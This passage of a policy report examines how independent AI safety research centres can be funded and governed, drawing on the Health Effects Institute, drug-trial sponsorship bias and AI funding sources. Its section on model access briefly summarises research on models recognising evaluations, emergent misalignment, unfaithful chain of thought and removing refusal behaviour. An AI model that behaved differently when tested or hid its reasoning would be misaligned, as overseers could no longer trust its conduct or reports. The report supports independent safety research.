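| Associate | $150,000 | Access to students for recruitment, a yearly meeting with professors, engagement with one research theme |
| Strategic | $300,000 | Meetings with professors twice a year, engagement with two themes and several research groups, support for a named project or scholar |

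Associate and strategic members can also add a visiting scholar, if Stanford's rules on visitors allow it. The center would like companies to commit for three years, although they renew each year.

The center shares all results from member-funded research with the other members and the public, and releases its software as open source. This is a good rule because it prevents a company from buying a result for its private use or paying to suppress one. A member that gives extra money can ask the center to spend it on a particular subject or professor, but the program director decides.

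But this rule applies only once somebody has done the research. The same brochure promises "direct influence on research direction" and invites strategic members to help professors define flagship projects about the company's most pressing problems. Suppose a member is worried about complying with a new law, and its chatbot also misleads people. The professors may well spend the year on compliance. They would publish everything they found, but nobody would learn that the chatbot misleads people.

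The brochure also tells companies that a link with Stanford signals to regulators, customers and the public that they are committed to responsible AI. CRAIG advertises a similar benefit. Members are therefore paying partly for reputational cover, and a centre that sells this has to be especially careful about which other benefits it sells them.

The danger at Stanford is modest so far, because the brochure lists no frontier developer as a member or sponsor. It names Torc Robotics, which makes self-driving trucks, and Accenture as "core" members, and NRI as an associate. Accenture does have an interest in Anthropic, which pays it to carry out evaluations. If OpenAI or Anthropic wanted to join at the top level, the center could leave out the promise of influence. Recruitment and regular meetings with professors would still be worth a good deal to them.

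### How the Health Effects Institute keeps sponsors out

The Health Effects Institute grew out of distrust between vehicle makers and their regulator, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1977 Congress required the companies to test the health effects of their vehicles' emissions. In *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022), Greenbaum, then the institute's president, recalled that each side produced science to defend its own position. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives decided they needed a better approach, and the institute opened in 1980.

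The US Environmental Protection Agency and the vehicle industry typically pay about equal shares of the Health Effects Institute's funding, according to the institute's *HEI Sponsors*. No director may be affiliated with a sponsor, and both sides must agree on the board, so either can block a candidate who seems too favourable to the other. The first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor.

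The firewall between the sponsors and the research begins below the board. The directors appoint a research committee and a separate review committee without consulting the sponsors. The table compares CRAIG's procedure with the one in the Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025).

| Step | CRAIG | Health Effects Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Setting priorities | Academics and members identify gaps together | The research committee decides after hearing from sponsors, scientists and others |
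| Judging proposals | The centre's leaders and the members | Outside experts, then the research committee |
| Final choice | Members vote | The committee recommends studies and the board approves them |
| Oversight | An adviser from industry | The research committee, with outside auditors for some studies |
| Reviewing results | The usual academic standards | The review committee, with outside experts |

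The institute has separate committees to select and review studies because scientists who chose a study could be tempted to defend it. The review committee can ask for revisions before it approves a report, and it writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses. The institute then publishes both together, free of charge.

The researchers can also publish in journals, but they must still give the institute a full report on every analysis they carried out, including those that found nothing. This prevents a common bias, unrelated to sponsors, in which scientists write up only their striking results. The institute also tries to make the underlying data available to other researchers.

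The institute never takes positions on policy. Greenbaum explained that the board did not want people to dismiss later findings as support for a position the institute had already taken. A safety centre might find this rule hard to accept. If its researchers discovered that a model could help someone make a pathogen, they would publish the evidence, perhaps with details removed, but could not call on the company to withdraw the model.

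HEI Energy's *Sponsors* describes the same firewall for a newer programme, whose sponsors include ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and Halliburton. The Health Effects Institute's annual report for 2025 describes two of the programme's studies. One found that oil and gas activity was the main source of air pollution around the sites it examined in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado. The other, more favourable to the industry, suggested that Colorado's rule keeping wells 2,000 feet from homes helps limit harmful exposure. The sponsors might not have funded the first study if they had chosen the projects themselves, though two studies can't prove that the firewall works.

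Sponsors still have some power. They suggest topics, comment on draft calls for proposals, agree on new directors and decide every five years whether to renew their funding. A committee that wanted to avoid offending them could choose uncontroversial subjects. The firewall makes it difficult for a sponsor to stop a particular study, but the institute has less protection against a gradual drift towards such subjects.

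### The reanalysis of two famous studies

The institute's most famous project checked other people's research. In 1997 the EPA set its first limits on fine particles, specks from engines and power stations that lodge deep in the lungs. The agency relied heavily on two studies: Harvard's Six Cities study, which had followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years, and a study of about half a million people based on American Cancer Society records. Both found higher death rates in places with dirtier air.

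The new limits were expensive, and industry groups and members of Congress questioned the studies and demanded the raw data. The Harvard researchers did not want to give the records to hostile critics because they had promised their participants confidentiality, but nobody could check the work without the records. According to Greenbaum, the EPA, industry and Congress all called for a reanalysis. Harvard and the Cancer Society agreed to let the institute organise one and gave its team access to all the data.

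Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa led the team. They first compared the data with the original records and repeated the calculations. Then they tried different statistical methods and looked for other explanations, such as differences in income or climate between cities.

The new team's analysis supported the original findings. Harvard had reported that the death rate in the dirtiest of the six cities was 26 per cent higher than in the cleanest, after adjusting for smoking and other risks. The new team got 28 per cent. For the Cancer Society study, the figure rose from 17 to 18 per cent. The team also found that the effect was stronger among people with less education, and that sulphur dioxide was associated with deaths too, so fine particles might not be the whole explanation.

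The Health Effects Institute published the results in 2000. By its own account, the reanalysis won praise as a landmark and strengthened the scientific case on fine particles. Opponents kept fighting the limits. An industry lawsuit against the 1997 standards lasted until a federal appeals court upheld them in 2002, and in 2013 a House of Representatives committee subpoenaed the EPA for data from the same two studies.

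The reanalysis established whether the original researchers had got their results right, though it did not end the political argument, and it would be unfair to expect that. The team could answer the factual question because it saw everything and because both sides had asked for the check before they knew the result. A company that disliked the result could hardly claim that its opponents had set up the check.

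### Criticism and money troubles

Independence can make research less relevant to policy. *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, said that officials at the EPA and in industry thought the institute's research credible and objective. But the EPA rated "at least 44 percent" of it as highly relevant to current policy. GAO recommended that the EPA and the institute discuss projects more openly so that they could agree on more of them. The institute was only six years old at the time. It now reports that the EPA's latest scientific assessments of four major pollutants cite 38 of its studies.

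Running a firewall is also expensive. In the year to June 2025, the Health Effects Institute spent $4.8 million on research studies and another $1.5 million on planning, selecting, managing and reviewing them. That is about 32 cents for every dollar of research, excluding general administration. CRAIG's members do much of this work themselves, so a centre that replaces them with independent scientists should budget for the added cost.

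The government's half of the funding has become the greater worry. In the same year, the EPA's grants for the institute's core air pollution research fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry gave about $5.3 million, much as before. If all of industry's money went to the core programme, companies paid about 70 per cent of the two sponsors' combined core funding. The EPA's payments for energy research rose enough to offset the fall, but that money was for a different subject. The institute spent $2.5 million more than it received and ended the year with $5.9 million in net assets, enough for about four and a half months of spending.

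Federal budget cuts could easily have made things worse. The Trump administration proposed cutting the EPA's budget by 55 per cent, according to Inside Climate News' *EPA Funding Salvaged in US Congress Spending Bill*. The American Thoracic Society's *Senate Appropriations Committee Provides Small Increase for NIH Cut for CDC* reports that a House committee supported dismantling the agency's research office, which the institute lists as a sponsor. In January 2026 Congress passed a budget that avoided most of the cuts. The agency has also made a grant towards the institute's plan for 2025 to 2030, according to HigherGov.

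That month the agency also announced that it would stop calculating the money and lives saved by rules on fine particles and ozone, according to Cleanfax's *New EPA Budget at All-Time Low*. These are two of the pollutants the institute has studied most. This wasn't a failure of the firewall, which can keep a sponsor from choosing or suppressing studies but can't make a government pay its share or take an interest in the findings.

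### Would a firewall work for AI?

The institute's 2025 report lists 19 vehicle and engine makers among its sponsors, so it could lose one without much trouble. An AI institute might have five or six frontier developers as sponsors. If one left, the institute could lose a fifth of its industry money and its access to that company's models.

With so few companies, a study is also more likely to single one out. Vehicle makers all produce much the same pollutants, so a study of how nitrogen dioxide affects children does not favour Ford over Toyota, whereas a study showing that a particular chatbot deceives its users is about one company's product. The institute's record is little guide to how sponsors would respond to a study like that. Another non-profit, not the institute, commissioned the road tests that helped expose Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. An AI institute could make its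 studies less likely to single out one company by testing every sponsor's models at once, as METR did with four companies in early 2026.

The institute is also slow. It called for studies on air pollution and Covid-19 in May 2020, only two months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. It published one of its Covid-19 reports in October 2025 and was still reviewing another that December. Researchers can publish in journals sooner, but by the time a comparable report on an AI model appeared, the model could be several generations out of date.

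Most of that delay comes from long studies and thorough reviews, so an AI institute could keep the firewall and speed up the rest. CRAIG planned to choose its projects in eleven weeks, and a committee of independent scientists could work as quickly. The institute could set aside money for the committee to award within days of an incident. It could then release short findings after a quick review and publish the full commentary later.

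Secrecy is harder to deal with. In the reanalysis, Harvard and the Cancer Society, rather than the car companies or the EPA, controlled the data and were willing to share it with a neutral team. In AI, the sponsors themselves hold the records of training runs and internal use. A developer with no vote on a project can still stop it by refusing access. So a firewall around the money is not enough, and developers would also have to promise certain kinds of access before they knew which studies the committee would choose.

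An AI institute also could not publish all its data, as the Health Effects Institute tries to do, because some of it would be dangerous or commercially sensitive. The review committee could partly make up for this by examining the confidential material and telling the public whether it supported the conclusions. Readers would have to trust the committee, but that is better than having to trust the developer. The reanalysis worked similarly, since the public never saw the participants' records either.

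The greatest difference is that the United States has no AI regulator like the EPA. Besides paying half the bills, the EPA had to agree to the board's appointment and could regulate on the basis of the findings. The law also already required carmakers to study their emissions. Companies that were going to face regulation anyway had good reason to want sound science, even if some of it went against them.

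No American body that deals with AI can do all this. The government's AI centre at NIST tests models but has no power over the companies. New York's RAISE Act imposes legal duties on companies but does not require them to pay for research. The European Union comes closest because it can enforce rules on the makers of general-purpose models, but American companies might not accept European officials as joint founders of a research institute.

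A group of foundations could replace the EPA's money and its say over the board, but not its legal power, so developers would find it easier to withdraw. Lawsuits might give them some reason to stay, because a company that has to defend its safety record in court can use research that a judge will believe. California is already suing OpenAI. Lawsuits are a weaker incentive than a regulator, and their effect will vary by company, but the founders could compensate by asking developers to pay for several years in advance.

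### Matching the design to the question

A simple test is to ask whether any sponsor would lose money, face new regulation or look bad if the answer came out badly. If none would, there is little harm in letting the members vote, and they may know better than professors which problems need solving. Good subjects for voting include:

- tools that find security holes in AI agents
- common formats for recording what an agent did
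- methods for proving that a piece of software meets its specification

Voting works best if the members are mainly companies that use AI, because these companies are harmed when AI fails and there are enough of them that no single company would dominate. There are too few frontier developers to easily reach the National Science Foundation's minimum of 12 memberships for four sites on their own.

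A firewall suits questions whose answers could embarrass the funders, such as whether models behave better when they detect a test, whether a popular training method makes them more deceptive, and whether the safety tests that developers rely on predict what happens after release. An AI developer might vote for such projects while it expects good news, but it would be unwise to build a centre on the assumption that it will always do so.

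The reanalysis is probably the easiest part of the Health Effects Institute's work to copy, because it needs neither a new regulator nor a five-year plan. When a developer and its critics disagree about an important safety claim, they could jointly ask an independent team to repeat the analysis with full access to the records, and agree beforehand that the team will publish whatever it finds. Choosing the team before the dispute starts would help a great deal, because nobody would yet know which side the evidence will favour.

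A university centre may want to use both designs, letting members vote on how to spend their fees while keeping a separate fund for projects that independent scientists choose and review. The membership contract could reserve a fixed share of every fee for the separate fund, to prevent members from cutting it when they dislike its results. A fifth of $600,000 would be $120,000 a year, enough for about two projects of the size that CRAIG supports. That is too little for serious work on frontier models, so most of the money for research that sponsors might dislike would have to come from other sources.

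## Raising money without depending on one sponsor

An AI safety centre can raise money from developers, governments and philanthropists, or draw income from an endowment. Evidence from other industries suggests that sponsors can bias research in two ways: by making a study's results look better than they should, or by steering researchers towards questions whose answers won't hurt the sponsor. Careful reviewers can catch some of the bias in results, but they can do much less about the choice of questions, because they can't review a study that nobody carried out. The best protection against sponsors influencing that choice is to have several sponsors with different interests, and to be able to survive the loss of any one of them.

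### Evidence from drug trials

Medicine offers the best evidence, because most reports of clinical trials declare who paid for them. Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research, reviewed 75 papers for its 2017 *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. Each paper had compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funders. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

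Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 out of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 76 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions matched their own results less often.

The usual signs of a badly run trial did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies were about as good at assigning patients to treatments at random and keeping track of them, and better at hiding who had received which treatment. Some of the bias probably enters earlier. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that the reviewers listed several ways a sponsor can influence a study, including how it frames the question and designs the trial. For example, a company might accurately measure how its new drug compares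 with a placebo when doctors want to know whether it works better than an older, cheaper drug.

Nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, so part of the gap may exist because companies pay for trials of drugs that already look promising. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate on whether products worked and low on conclusions. Only four papers compared the harms that studies reported, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference. This limits how well the review applies to AI safety, which is mostly the study of harms.

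Newer evidence from clinical trials suggests that mixed funding helps reduce bias towards sponsors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with company money. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded by companies alone and in 80 per cent of those that also had other funders. Heavily cited trials are an unusual sample, and companies may prefer to fund their best prospects alone, which could explain some of the gap. Publishing a trial's full plan made no clear difference, so transparency does not seem to substitute for other sponsors.

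### The tobacco companies' research council

In 1954 American tobacco companies set up a committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund independent research on smoking and health. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how it worked. The council had distinguished scientists as advisers, and much of the research was good. By 1986 it claimed to have spent more than $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 papers.

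But most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers, not scientists, usually decided what to fund, and they rejected proposals that treated smoking as dangerous or nicotine as addictive. They preferred basic research on cancer, or studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets.

Someone who checked all 2,600 papers for errors could have missed the problem. The public learned how the council really worked only when lawsuits exposed the companies' documents in the 1990s. Until then, the companies got a good deal of credit for their generosity. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, for example, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that had received the council's grants.

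The council pooled money from several companies and had a scientific advisory board, and people now recommend both for AI research. Neither helped much, because the companies all wanted the same thing and their lawyers controlled the money.

### Technology companies and AI academics

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies influence academics in much the same way. They looked up the funding of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, and found enough information to classify 149. Of these, 77 (52 per cent) had received grants or awards from a large technology company. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, the figure was 19 out of 33 (58 per cent), rising to 32 when past jobs, internships and funding for graduate study were included.

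These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. Abdalla and Abdalla counted awards from any point in a professor's career. Another 16 professors who had published on AI ethics disclosed too little to classify, so the true share with company grants could be from 39 to 71 per cent. Their tables also show that 58 per cent of AI professors in general had company grants, so companies do not seem to have singled out ethicists. Most importantly, they did not test whether the money changed anyone's findings. They admit that they cannot prove any intent to influence academics, and that the four elite universities they studied are not typical.

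Their paper got a mixed response. *The paper has been very divisive* (Williams, 2021) reports that academics at one conference rejected it as "conspiratorial". Mohamed Abdalla told Williams that many academics care about the problem, but the first to give up company money will probably just lose the funding. VentureBeat covered the paper days after Timnit Gebru, who studied AI ethics at Google, lost her job there in a dispute over her research. She said that the field needed better options than corporate and military funding. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) draws on the brothers' argument and objects that five of an AI policy article's 17 authors had not disclosed their ties to companies.

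More recent studies cover more papers but leave the same gap. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that about one in three peer-reviewed papers on language processing has an industry conflict of interest, but does not claim that this is harmful in itself. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that papers funded by large technology companies attract more citations and increasingly cite one another. This could mean that companies are narrowing the field's interests, that they fund the strongest groups, or that many researchers now work on large models that only companies can afford to train.

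The Cochrane review compared the findings of sponsored and independent drug research, but none of these studies makes that comparison for AI safety. A new centre could do so fairly cheaply if enough researchers disclosed their funding.

### Company grants and pooled funds

Grants directly from companies can help a student finish a project, but they tend to be too small to support a centre, and they often come partly in kind. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, offers outside researchers a monthly stipend, computing support and mentors from OpenAI's staff. It does not give them access to the company's internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that releases models anyone can download, offers up to $50,000 in credits for its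 model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

Pooled funds are larger and put some distance between the company and the researcher. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, started the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million from companies and philanthropists. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that an independent non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first. An outside manager may not stay, so the founding agreement for such a fund should specify who chooses the next one.

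The UK's AI Security Institute runs a bigger funding pool, the Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems act as people intend. *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, put the total at £27 million in February 2026. The institute had just awarded the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, and planned a second round for that summer. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business, public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, and several philanthropic funds.

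A typical grant is between £50,000 and £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI says its money does not influence which projects are funded, and the institute was already choosing them before OpenAI joined. However, Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, among the project's expert advisers. This doesn't mean he favours the company, but a fund in this position should publish which decisions each adviser stays out of.

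The project supports research in fields such as economics, game theory and cryptography. Much of this research is valuable, but little of it is likely to embarrass a developer. One way to check for bias in the choice of questions is to count how many of the 60 projects test the backers' own products.

Governments also fund centres directly, as New York plans to do at Binghamton. A government's interests differ from a developer's, so public money is useful even though elections can change the government's priorities.

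### Philanthropy

Philanthropists are more willing than most funders to pay for a whole organisation. The largest in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, started in 2011. Its chief executive reported that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025 (Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*), and it was on track for $2 billion in 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. However, a good part of its work is on global health and farm animals.

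In November 2025 Coefficient Giving granted $36 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that later helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Coefficient Giving has since opened Project Tailwind, a programme for people founding AI safety organisations. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* lists grants of up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for exceptional teams.

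Other philanthropic calls are smaller. In autumn 2026 the Astralis Foundation offered a total of about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer (*Middle Powers and Transformative AI*). It expected most grants to be between $100,000 and $2 million, and promised decisions within eight weeks.

A field that relies on Coefficient Giving relies largely on one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Tuna told Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, that other donors contributed over $200 million in 2025. That is roughly a fifth of the year's total. Coefficient Giving may also be wrong about which questions are important, and a centre that depended on it would have trouble studying those it overlooked.

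### Why philanthropy can depend on AI share prices

Much of the new philanthropic money will come from people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 18 November 2026, at $83 each. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources of charitable money that depend on those shares:

| Source | Estimated value | What could delay or reduce it |
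|---|---|---|
| The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company owns | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Anthropic has announced no timetable for giving it away |
| Employees' pledges, with matching gifts from Anthropic | $76 billion at $95 a share | Sales restrictions of up to 180 days, and donor funds with no deadline for spending |
| The seven co-founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | The pledges are not legally binding, and sales restrictions last up to a year |

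The combined estimate for the fund and the employees' gifts fell from $156 billion to $144 billion within days because the share price fell. Most of these donors have not chosen what to support, and AI safety will compete with causes such as global health. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. A centre that needs to pay salaries next year shouldn't count on this money.

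Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming a "derivative" of AI companies' valuations. This creates two problems for a centre. If AI shares crash, its company sponsors and philanthropic donors may cut their funding at the same time. And if the centre discovers a serious problem with a company's model, the finding may reduce a donor's wealth. The centre's staff will know this even if the donor behaves well.

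Grantmakers have begun to discuss the danger. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading developers lost, say, 80 per cent of their value within two years. One commenter cited Claude's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of this, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large donor, also have much of their wealth in AI.

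Another comment on Chen's list suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. This is only partly convincing, since people would still be using the existing models, and companies short of money might well cut their own safety teams.

A centre can partly protect itself by asking donors to pledge dollars rather than shares. A pledge of 100,000 Anthropic shares was worth $9.7 million at the end of the first trading day and $8.8 million two trading days later. If a donor does give shares, the centre should sell them as soon as it can, which also removes its stake in the company.

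### Levies and endowments

A levy would spare researchers from asking each company for money. Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At 2025 spending levels, each leading company would pay between $10 million and $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and would choose and pay the people who assess the companies' models.

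Koivula and Tlaie want to avoid a repeat of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning millions from Enron in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. They would also rotate assessors between companies after a set period. That is sensible for audits but less so for research, since a centre may need years to understand how a company trains its models.

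The proposed levy would be voluntary, so a company could stop paying when it disliked the results. A law could make the levy compulsory, but it would still raise less if companies cut their spending on AI, which is likely to happen in the same years that philanthropists feel poorer.

An endowment like the one Wallsten proposes gives the most security, but it has to be 20 to 25 times the centre's yearly budget. The trustees should limit its holdings of AI shares. Otherwise, when AI shares fall, the endowment will shrink along with the centre's other funding.

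### Terms that protect a centre

A centre should ask sponsors for several years' money in advance. A five-year promise is worth much less than cash, because a sponsor that is losing money or dislikes the centre's latest paper can find a reason to break it. If a company will not pay for all five years at once, it could pay for two and top up the account each year, so that the centre always has time to find a replacement sponsor. The contract should allow refunds for fraud or misuse of the money but not for disappointing results.

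A pooled fund helps if someone outside the companies decides how to spend it. The tobacco council shows the risk of letting the companies decide. Mohamed Abdalla suggested to Williams that a central body could manage industry money for elite universities, though he doubted that senior computer scientists with close ties to companies would accept it. A single centre can also put its sponsors' money in one account and let an independent committee allocate it, as the Health Effects Institute does.

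A centre would also be wise to cap the share of its funding that any one sponsor provides. The calculation should include compute, seconded staff and gifts from any fund the sponsor controls, so a grant from the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund would count as Anthropic's money. Donations from philanthropists whose wealth is mostly in one company's shares are harder to classify. The centre could list these donations separately and publish its figures with and without them.

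No study establishes what the cap should be. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* cites research in which industry funding was associated with higher output up to a point, after which the benefit disappeared. But that point varied by discipline, and the research measured output rather than independence. A cap of 20 per cent seems a reasonable start, because most organisations could lose a fifth of their income without closing.

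Reserves give a centre time to replace a sponsor. Organisations often measure them in months of total spending, which shows how long they could operate if every sponsor withdrew at once. A centre should also work out how long its reserves could replace its largest sponsor's funding, so that the director knows whether the centre can risk displeasing that sponsor.

Finally, a centre should publish its funding contracts, with the amounts, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps to the cap and look for clauses about what the sponsor can see or delay. Abdalla and Abdalla could not classify 118 of their 267 professors because those professors had published too little about their funding, and they recommend that every researcher post a complete list of funders online. Drug trials show that disclosure does not remove bias on its own, but nobody could have measured the bias in those trials without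 it.

### A worked example

Suppose a centre receives $20 million a year in cash: $2 million from each of four companies, $6 million from government and $6 million from philanthropists. Its funding looks well diversified. One of the companies also supplies compute worth $10 million a year. The centre has a reserve of $10 million.

| | Counting cash alone | Counting compute too |
|---|---|---|
| The company's yearly contribution | $2 million | $12 million |
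| The centre's yearly resources | $20 million | $30 million |
| The company's share | 10% | 40% |
| How long the reserve would last if the company left | 5 years | 10 months |

The second column is the realistic one if the centre needs the compute and would otherwise have to buy it at full price. Ten months is a short time to find $12 million a year, and everyone at the centre will know that. A director who counted only cash could honestly tell the public that no company provides more than a tenth of her budget, while her researchers avoided upsetting the company that supplies their compute.

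Cash in advance would help only slightly. If the company had paid for three years and left after one, the centre would still have $4 million. The reserve would then have to cover only the compute, and would last a year instead of ten months. A contract requiring a year's notice before the company withdrew its compute would help more. During the first year, the reserve would have to replace only the $2 million in cash, so it would last 20 months.

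A 20 per cent cap would address the problem more directly. Of the centre's $30 million in total resources, the company could give no more than $6 million, perhaps its $2 million in cash and $4 million in compute. The centre would have to find another $6 million in compute elsewhere, perhaps from a government, before it could start the same research. If the company then left, even without notice, the reserve would last 20 months.

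A crash in AI shares would be worse than losing any one company. If all four companies left, and the philanthropists' money also turned out to come from AI, the centre would lose $24 million of its $30 million a year. The reserve would last five months, and after that the centre would have only the government's $6 million a year.

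## Obtaining compute and access to models

A funded centre still needs chips to run experiments and models to study. Anyone can rent chips, but only the developer can let outsiders look inside a closed model or try one it has not released. The access a centre must request depends on the study, and a developer cannot revoke access that did not require its permission.

### What each kind of study needs

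The simplest studies use the same access to models that any customer can buy. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model did far better than chance, though not as well as people.

Other studies require fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further on new examples. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code.

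Some questions can be answered only by reading a model's raw chain of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers put hints in exam questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. An outsider could easily repeat the experiment on R1, because DeepSeek publishes the weights, but some developers show customers only a summary of the reasoning.

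Researchers need a model's weights to study its internal activity. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) examined 13 models that anyone can download. They found one pattern of internal activity in each model that controlled whether it refused harmful requests. When they suppressed the pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing.

A few studies involve training models from scratch. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data, then tried to train that knowledge back into the finished models. The models resisted this well. The experiment required new models because existing ones had already been trained on such text.

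Unreleased models are the hardest to access, and some will never have a public interface. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic has a "Model 2" that is somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 and will stay inside the company. Outsiders can sometimes learn about such models without using them. Globaia reports that METR used internal data, staff interviews and the test scores of unreleased models to estimate how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR estimated the pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025.

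The costs below are rough estimates for a single study.

| What the study needs | Likely compute or fees | Who can grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions through an ordinary interface | Hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars | No one, since any customer can pay |
| Fine-tuning | Under $100 for a small job, more for repeated ones | The developer, if the model is closed |
| Raw chain of thought | Much the same as ordinary questions | The developer, if the model is closed |
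| Weights and internal activity | Two to eight chips for several weeks | The developer, if the model is closed |
| Training from scratch | Thousands of chip-hours or far more | Whoever supplies the chips |
| Unreleased models | Little, if the company runs the model | Only the developer |

Open models are now close substitutes for closed ones in many studies. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson put the gap between the best open and closed models at four months in May 2026. A centre still needs the developer's help to study a particular company's product, since a rival's open model may have been trained quite differently.

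### What to ask a developer for

Researchers have common names for the depth of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels:

- black-box access, which lets a tester send questions and read the output
- grey-box access, which adds fine-tuning and a limited view of the model's internal activity
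- white-box access, which lets her see and change everything inside the model

Deeper access to a model makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability. A model may refuse to help with a weapon because it can't or because it was trained to refuse, and testers may not be able to tell which by only asking it questions. They often can if they fine-tune the model to stop refusing.

Terms such as "black-box" and "grey-box" are too loose for a contract. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning as grey-box access, and they count access to a "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse harmful requests, as black-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts both in a separate category called "outside-the-box", along with training data, source code and logs. A company could in good faith promise grey-box access without intending to include fine-tuning, so an agreement should list each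 thing the researchers may do.

A centre should also seek access to documents. Knowing the model's hidden instructions and the company's own test results helps a centre interpret its findings, and sometimes the documents are worth studying by themselves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined the evidence on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no", an error METR could not have found by questioning the model. The review agreed that the risk was very low but considered the evidence inadequate to establish it.

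The last thing to specify is how long access lasts. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed. Longer access has a drawback, because the company may change the model before release. Research centres are under less time pressure than evaluators, since most of their questions do not have to be answered by launch day. But they need the company to keep the version they studied available after it releases a newer one, or nobody will be able to repeat their experiments.

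### What one project costs

O'Brien's study, which filtered dangerous biology out of training data, is a useful example for estimating costs because it needed chips but no company's permission. Training takes about six calculations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model reads. Each of the study's main models had 6.9 billion weights and read 550 billion tokens, which required about 2.3 × 10²² calculations. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for this work, can do nearly 10¹⁵ calculations a second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. Training one model would therefore take about 16,000 chip-hours.

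The comparison needs at least two models, one trained on the filtered text and one on all the text, so the total is 32,000 chip-hours. With 64 chips, training both would take 500 hours, or about three weeks.

iXBT's *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) put the market rate for renting an H100 near $3 an hour in August. Nebius, which rents out chips, raised its price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

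| Price | Per chip-hour | Two training runs | With as many hours again for failed runs and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market rate, August 2026 | $3.00 | $96,000 | $192,000 |
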